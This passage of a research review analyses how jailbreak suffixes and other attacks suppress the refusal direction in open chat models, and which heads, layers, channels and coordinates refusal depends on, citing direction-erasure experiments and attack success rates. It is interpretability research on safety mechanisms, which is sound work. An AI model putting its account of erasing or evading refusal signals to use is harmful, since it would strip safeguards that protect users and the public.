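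That inference is uncertain, though. Weakening the suffix in an early layer changes the queries in later layers, so later heads may attend to the harmful words again. Normalisation could also increase the request's share once the suffix contributes less. That effect would be strongest in Gemma 2, where the defence also works best, but three models are too few to show that the two are related.

### Does the harm signal survive?

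A suffix that blocks the refusal direction could leave the model's recognition of harm intact. *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this in Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model. The researchers derived a harmfulness direction from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions and used it to classify new ones. Accuracy was above 90% both with and without an adversarial suffix, even though the suffix reduced the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 99% to 16%.

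The remaining signal could also be used to restore refusals. Amplifying whatever harmfulness signal each request produced raised refusals of harmful requests under the suffix from 16% to 83%. The model still followed 92% of harmless instructions, down from 98%.

Arditi and colleagues note that this contrasts with their result, in which the suffix suppressed the refusal direction. The two findings are compatible if the directions measure different things, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives good reason to think they do. A suffix doesn't change the vectors of the harmful words before it, so any harm signal at the request's tokens must survive. The refusal direction at the template tokens depends on attention to carry that signal forward.

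Classification accuracy can also stay high when the harm signal weakens substantially. If harmful requests normally score about 10 on the harmfulness direction and harmless ones about 0, a suffix could cut the harmful scores to 5 and a classifier could still tell the two groups apart. *Representation Engineering* therefore shows that the harm signal remained detectable, but not that it stayed at full strength.

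In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured the strength of the surviving signal in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They collected 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3, each with a harmful request that the model refused and an attack version that succeeded. The attacks included GCG suffixes and other types, such as rewritten requests and prompts with many examples.

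They took the refusal direction from the middle of the network and traced it backwards through the OV circuits to find a matching direction for each earlier head. A head's score is the projection of its output onto this direction just before the answer. It can therefore capture what a head contributes through later heads, which direct attribution misses, but it leaves out the MLP layers. Among the heads that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, Yin, Han and Li distinguished three groups:

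| Response to successful attacks | Llama 2 7B (480 heads) | Llama 3 8B (416 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | 43 | 80 |
| Lower score | 20 | 21 |
| Higher score | 19 | 17 |

More than 60% of the heads with lower scores were in the first four layers, while those with higher scores were mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend heavily on the threshold. In Llama 3, a slightly stricter threshold gives 7 heads with lower scores, and a slightly looser one gives 45. The broader finding, that attacks weaken some heads and leave others active, doesn't depend on the exact counts.

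The attack weakened the signal in the middle and later layers but left much of it. The average absolute activation fell by 44% in Llama 2, from 0.397 to 0.222, and by 28% in Llama 3, from 0.0086 to 0.0062. When the researchers also suppressed the heads with higher scores, it fell further, to 0.181 in Llama 2 and 0.0053 in Llama 3. Absolute values count activity against refusal the same as activity towards it, so the signal in favour of refusal may have fallen by more than these figures suggest.

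A partial loss can still prevent a refusal if later components respond only above a threshold, as in the earlier three-number example. Yin, Han and Li did not test whether later components have such a threshold.

Pushing the outputs of the weakened heads away from refusal made both models answer most plain harmful requests, while the same push on random heads rarely did. This shows that an attack could work through these heads, but it doesn't show that suffixes depend on them, because the artificial push may be stronger than the change a suffix causes.

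Another analysis divided each head's score among the tokens of the prompt. For the weakened heads, the attack text lowered the score by a median of about 1.5 standard deviations, while the words of the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Both results are consistent with the heads attending to the attack text instead of the request. But the calculation measures each contribution relative to the average for harmless requests, so a negative contribution can mean that the attack text carries less refusal signal than harmless text normally does, even if it doesn't write against refusal.

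Other jailbreaks affect the two signals differently. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three in Llama 3.1 8B but left out suffix attacks, which Arditi and colleagues had already analysed. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harm signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. Rewritten requests suppressed the harm signal, and the model complied even though they still activated the refusal direction. In all three cases, the harm signal reappeared while the model was writing its answer, though only moderately for requests disguised as code.

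### Suffix prompts with near-normal refusal writing

Weng and colleagues compared four kinds of jailbreak in three chat models, and their results at first seem to conflict with the account from the small Qwen model. They used the average refusal writing score of selected MLP layers, which measures how much these layers raise refusal words over compliance words. GCG suffixes left this score close to its level on plain harmful requests. The other three kinds of attack lowered it more and succeeded more often.

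These averages cover every prompt in a group, including those the models refused. If 10 out of 100 suffix prompts succeed with a writing score of 0, and the other 90 fail with a normal score of 10, the average is 9. That looks almost normal, even though every successful attack eliminated the writing. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, chose a suffix they knew worked on their model.

The results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that many suffixes fail because they don't sufficiently reduce what the model writes to the refusal direction. The large differences in strength among the Gemma suffixes also support this. But some suffixes could succeed even when the model writes to the refusal direction normally, and group averages could hide those cases. To check, researchers would need to project the output of each attention and MLP layer onto the refusal direction, separately for successful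 and failed prompts.

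## How few components does refusal depend on?

A component can write to the refusal direction even if refusal doesn't depend on that component. Siu and colleagues therefore searched four models for a small group of attention and MLP layers whose writes are necessary for refusal. The experiment suppresses refusal to find where the network assembles the signal.

### Narrowing down the writers

Siu and colleagues erased the direction from the outputs of individual components before those outputs joined the residual stream, whereas Arditi and colleagues erased it from the whole stream. Siu and colleagues could therefore choose which components to include. The candidates were the embedding and every attention and MLP layer upstream of the point where they measured the direction, from 27 components in Gemma 2 2B to 39 in Qwen 3 4B.

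Even 27 components form more than 134 million possible sets. The researchers therefore started with all the components and dropped them from the set one at a time, which let each dropped component write the direction again. They did this in two stages:

1. They measured how much each set lowered the average projection of harmful requests onto the direction. They kept dropping the component that made the least difference, as long as the remaining set achieved 95% of the full reduction. This stage is fast because the model doesn't have to write answers.
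2. The model then answered 463 harmful requests, and a judge model labelled the answers. The researchers again dropped the component that made the least difference, and stopped when any further drop would have lowered attack success by more than 5 percentage points.

They tested the final sets on 512 new requests. The last two columns give attack success as a percentage of the rate they reached by erasing the direction from the stream:

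| Model | Components in the set | Share of upstream components | Direction erased from the set | Direction erased from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 11 of 39 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |

Erasing the direction from the set tests whether refusal needs the set's writes. Erasing it from the other components, so that only the set still writes it, tests whether those writes are enough for refusal. In Gemma and Phi, refusal needs the set's writes, and they are nearly always enough. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the lost refusals, because erasing the direction from the sets, using about half of its coordinates, lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test by less than 2 percentage points in all four models.

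The higher figures for the rest in Qwen and Mistral partly reflect requests that these models probably answer anyway. In a control that erased a random direction, attack success was about 11% of the full effect in both models and below 2% in the other two. Subtracting this baseline leaves an effect of roughly 7 percentage points in Mistral and 24 in Qwen.

Siu and colleagues suggest that these two models encode refusal more redundantly. The Qwen result suggests that the signal is spread more widely, but not that it is redundant in the sense of the earlier OR gate. Erasing the direction from either group of components reduces refusals, so some refusals seem to need both groups to write it.

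In every model, the unselected components outnumber the selected ones, yet erasing the direction from the unselected ones has much less effect, so the components can't all contribute equally. But the selected components account for only 50–63% of the direction, which leaves 37–50% to the others. A threshold could explain why erasing that large share has so little effect. Suppose the selected components write 6 units, the others write 4, and the model refuses at 5 or more. Erasing what the selected components write leaves 4 units, so the model complies, while erasing what the others write leaves 6, so it still refuses.

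A threshold could also explain why, at the start of the second stage, with the direction erased from all the remaining candidates, letting any one of them write it again hardly changed attack success. The researchers call this redundancy, but it shows only that no single component's write could bring refusals back.

### How stable the sets are

The stopping rules are arbitrary, so Siu and colleagues repeated the search with stricter and looser ones. The resulting sets contained between 20% and 56% of the upstream components. In Mistral, they ranged from 7 to 14 components.

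The researchers report that attack success stayed within about 5 percentage points of the main result at every setting. Their figures support this for all settings except one. When they loosened the first-stage cut-off from 95% to 90%, attack success fell by 2 points in Gemma, 13 in Mistral, 18 in Phi and 20 in Qwen.

The search also has to choose between components that make almost the same difference. Such ties occurred at 55–73% of the second-stage steps. The researchers normally broke them by the components' names, so they ran the search three more times per model with random choices:

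| Model | In all four sets | In only some sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9 | 8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 8 | 4 |

Attack success varied by at most 2.8 percentage points between sets within a model, so the sets work about equally well. Each model has a stable core of components, but the full list depends partly on chance. In Phi, 17 of the 29 upstream components appeared in at least one set.

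### Layers and heads that refusal can do without

A small replication of the 13-model study tested whether refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depends on layer 12, the layer with the most effective direction. Erasing layer 12's direction throughout the network gave an attack success rate of 97% on 100 harmful requests. Erasing each layer's own direction from that layer also gave 97%, and doing so in every layer except layer 12 gave 98%. The replication's conclusion was that no single layer is necessary.

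The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. It erased directions from the running stream, leaving out only layer 12. Anything layer 12 adds is still in the stream at layer 13, where the next erasure removes most of it if the two layers' directions are similar. The result shows that researchers don't need to intervene at layer 12, but refusal might still depend on what layer 12 writes.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* provides more direct evidence. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, knocking out any one of the 336 attention heads left every refusal in place. Across the small models it studied, the paper found no single direction, subspace, layer or head that accounts for refusal. It did not test individual MLP neurons or sparse features, so a compact mechanism could still exist there.

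The null result for directions doesn't contradict the 13-model study by Arditi and colleagues, which tested whether erasing a direction removes refusals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested whether adding one could selectively restore them.

The null result for heads doesn't contradict the elimination experiment either, because refusal can depend on a group of components even if it survives the removal of any one of them. Phi-4-mini also kept refusing after Frank removed its gate head. Testing even pairs of heads would be a much larger search, since 336 heads form 56,280 pairs.

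### Weights in early and late layers

*C-ΔΘ* looks for refusal in a smaller unit, the output channel of an MLP layer. A channel consists of the weights that determine the vector one neuron adds to the residual stream. The method ranks channels by their EAP-IG scores and selects the top 15–20%, which contain less than 5% of the model's parameters. The researchers fixed this share in advance, so it doesn't measure how few weights refusal depends on.

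In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the selected channels are in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with few in between. The selections for five categories of harm overlap substantially. On average, 57% of the channels selected for at least one of two categories are selected for both, compared with about 11% for random selections of the same size.

This pattern differs from the elimination experiment, where the sets include many MLP layers just before the middle of the network. Part of the difference may come from the scoring method, because *C-ΔΘ* compares runs in which the same request is followed by either a refusal phrase or a compliance phrase. Early layers may score highly because the words they process differ between the runs, and the last layer may score highly because the outcome measure is the prediction of the next word. The method also covers only MLP channels, so it can't identify attention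 heads that write the refusal direction.

To check the selection, the researchers strengthened refusal with an update limited to the selected weights, then repeated this with an equal number of the lowest-scoring channels. These are the average refusal rates for harmful requests across the five categories, calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Unaltered | Lowest-scoring channels updated | Highest-scoring channels updated |
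|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 45% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 65% | 69% |

The highest-scoring channels work better, but the lowest-scoring ones still produce about half of the increase in Llama and more than 90% of it in Gemma. Training can evidently build refusal into many different weights, so a successful update is only weak evidence that existing refusals depend on the weights it changed.

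### How many coordinates carry the direction

The refusal direction is a list of thousands of numbers, its coordinates, and some may matter more than others. Siu and colleagues selected the smallest set $S$ of coordinates that holds 95% of the direction's squared length:

$$\sum_{i \in S} r_i^2 \;\ge\; 0.95\,\|r\|^2.$$

This took 51–54% of the coordinates. Erasing the direction from the stream in only those coordinates had 97–102% of the full effect, and also limiting the erasure to the selected components had 86–99%. The researchers conclude that the direction is sparse because it partly lines up with the stream's coordinate axes.

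However, a random direction would look just as sparse. The coordinates of the refusal direction roughly follow a bell curve, and for any bell curve centred on zero, the largest 55% of the values account for 95% of the squared length. We would therefore expect to need about half the coordinates even without any special alignment.

The researchers tried to rule this out by randomly rotating the refusal direction and selecting the same number of its largest coordinates. Erasing the result had only 0.6–11.2% of the full effect. But they didn't rotate the model's activations too, so the rotation produced an unrelated direction. Erasing it would probably have little effect on refusal even with all its coordinates. A better control would rotate both and test whether erasing the largest half of the new coordinates still works.

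Cheng and colleagues found stronger evidence of sparsity with a different selection rule. They scored each coordinate of the steering vector by how much a small change in it would affect the model's preference for the steered words, averaged over the same intermediate steps as in EAP-IG, and set the lowest-scoring coordinates to zero. Steering kept most of its effect with about 15% of the coordinates in Gemma 2 2B, 12% in Qwen 3 8B and 4% in Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama, keeping just 9 of the 3,072 coordinates lowered attack success on another set of harmful requests by only about 5%.

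Simpler rules for choosing which coordinates to drop also worked up to a point. Steering kept most of its effect when the researchers dropped a random 40% of the coordinates or the smallest 80%. The random 60% that remain hold about 60% of the vector's squared length, and the largest 20% hold about 65% if the coordinates follow a bell curve. Both rules may therefore stop working once too little of the original vector remains.

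This doesn't explain the Llama result, because even the largest 4% of values from a bell curve account for only 24% of the squared length. A few coordinates in Llama seem to have an unusually strong influence on later components.

Any component can write to any coordinate, so a refusal direction with only a few large coordinates could still depend on many components. Siu and colleagues found that different components write most strongly to different coordinates, and that these don't match the refusal direction's largest coordinates. The direction's pattern of large and small coordinates appears only when the writes are added together.

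### Why the same signal can look sparse or distributed

Whether a signal looks sparse depends first on the unit. In OLMo-3-7B, 67 heads account for 80% of the writing by attention heads, as Reblitz-Richardson measured it. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 32 layers with 32 heads each for this model, or 1,024 heads in total. Only the 544 heads up to layer 16 could contribute to the direction he measured:

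| Heads | Share of the measured writing | Share of all heads | Share of heads up to layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 45% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 67 | 80% | 6.5% | 12.3% |

This result can reasonably be called distributed, since 67 heads is too many for a small circuit. It can also reasonably be called sparse, since reaching 80% would take 436 of the 544 heads if they all wrote equally.

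Counting in larger units makes the signal look more widespread. The top ten heads are 1% of all heads, but they belong to five of the 17 attention layers up to layer 16, or 29%. That is about the same share as the smallest sets in the elimination experiment, which counted whole layers.

The share is even smaller when measured by weights. According to the model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), each head has its own keys and values, which puts it at about 2.1 million weights. The 67 heads together make up roughly 2% of the model's 7 billion weights.

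The studies also differ in what they test and where they set the cut-off:

| Study | Unit | Test | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Attention or MLP layer | Does erasing the direction from these outputs stop refusal? | Any further drop costs more than 5 points | 28–48% of upstream components |
| Cheng and colleagues | Connection | Do these connections carry the steering effect alone? | 85% of the effect | 8–11% of later connections |
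| Reblitz-Richardson | Attention head | How much does each head write? | 80% of the measured writing | 6.5% of all heads |
| *C-ΔΘ* | MLP output channel | Which channels have the highest scores? | Top 15–20%, fixed in advance | Under 5% of parameters |
| *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* | Attention head | Does knocking out one head stop refusal? | Coherent harmful answers | No head |

The number of components depends on the cut-off because a few strong components account for the first part of the signal, while the rest is spread across components that each contribute a little, as in OLMo-3.

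The number of heads that count can change depending on whether the test is for sufficiency or necessity. In Llama 2, the six heads found by patching can trigger refusal, but none of them is necessary for it.
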